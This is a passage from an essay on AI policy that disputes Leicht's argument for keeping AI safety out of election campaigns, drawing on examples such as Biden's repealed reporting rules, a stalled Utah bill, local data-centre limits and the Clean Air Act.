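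That answer works for ordinary delegation but fits his proposal badly. Voters can judge a record only if somebody tells them about it, and he wants the best-funded groups in the field to keep the subject out of campaigns. His plan also relies on other people ignoring it, because he thinks companies will compromise out of fear of a populist backlash. They would not fear one if every advocate had agreed not to encourage it.

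### Rules without voters behind them

The best reply to Leicht is that rules made without public attention are easy to remove. President Biden's reporting requirements for large models, which Congress never voted on, ended as soon as Trump returned to office. Utah's bill had unanimous support in committee, but a letter from the White House stopped it. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the midterms that no AI law can pass the US Senate without 60 votes. When there are so many ways to block a law, a lack of public attention mostly helps those who prefer the present arrangement, in which AI companies make the decisions.

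Public attention has protected AI rules in practice. Leicht describes the coalition that defeated the ten-year moratorium as ranging from artists in Nashville to people who fear human extinction. Its members shared little beyond wanting states to keep their power to regulate AI, and Leicht concedes that public attention is good at stopping things. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than the industry's money.

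But voters who want cheaper electricity do not necessarily support safety testing. A 25-megawatt limit in an Ohio township does not change a model's ability to write a computer virus, and analysts expect some projects to move to other states. After Bores lost, Transformer concluded that AI safety was not yet a winning issue even among Democratic primary voters. A campaign that combines the two issues may win a law on data centres but none on frontier models, which is roughly the imprecise result Leicht predicts.

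The Clean Air Act provides evidence for both sides of this argument. Under pressure from a public newly concerned about the environment, Congress ordered carmakers to cut some emissions by 90% within about five years, which engineers said they could not do. Officials and later Congresses postponed the deadline several times. Still, most new American cars had catalytic converters from the 1975 model year, and the law has remained in force under every president since Nixon.
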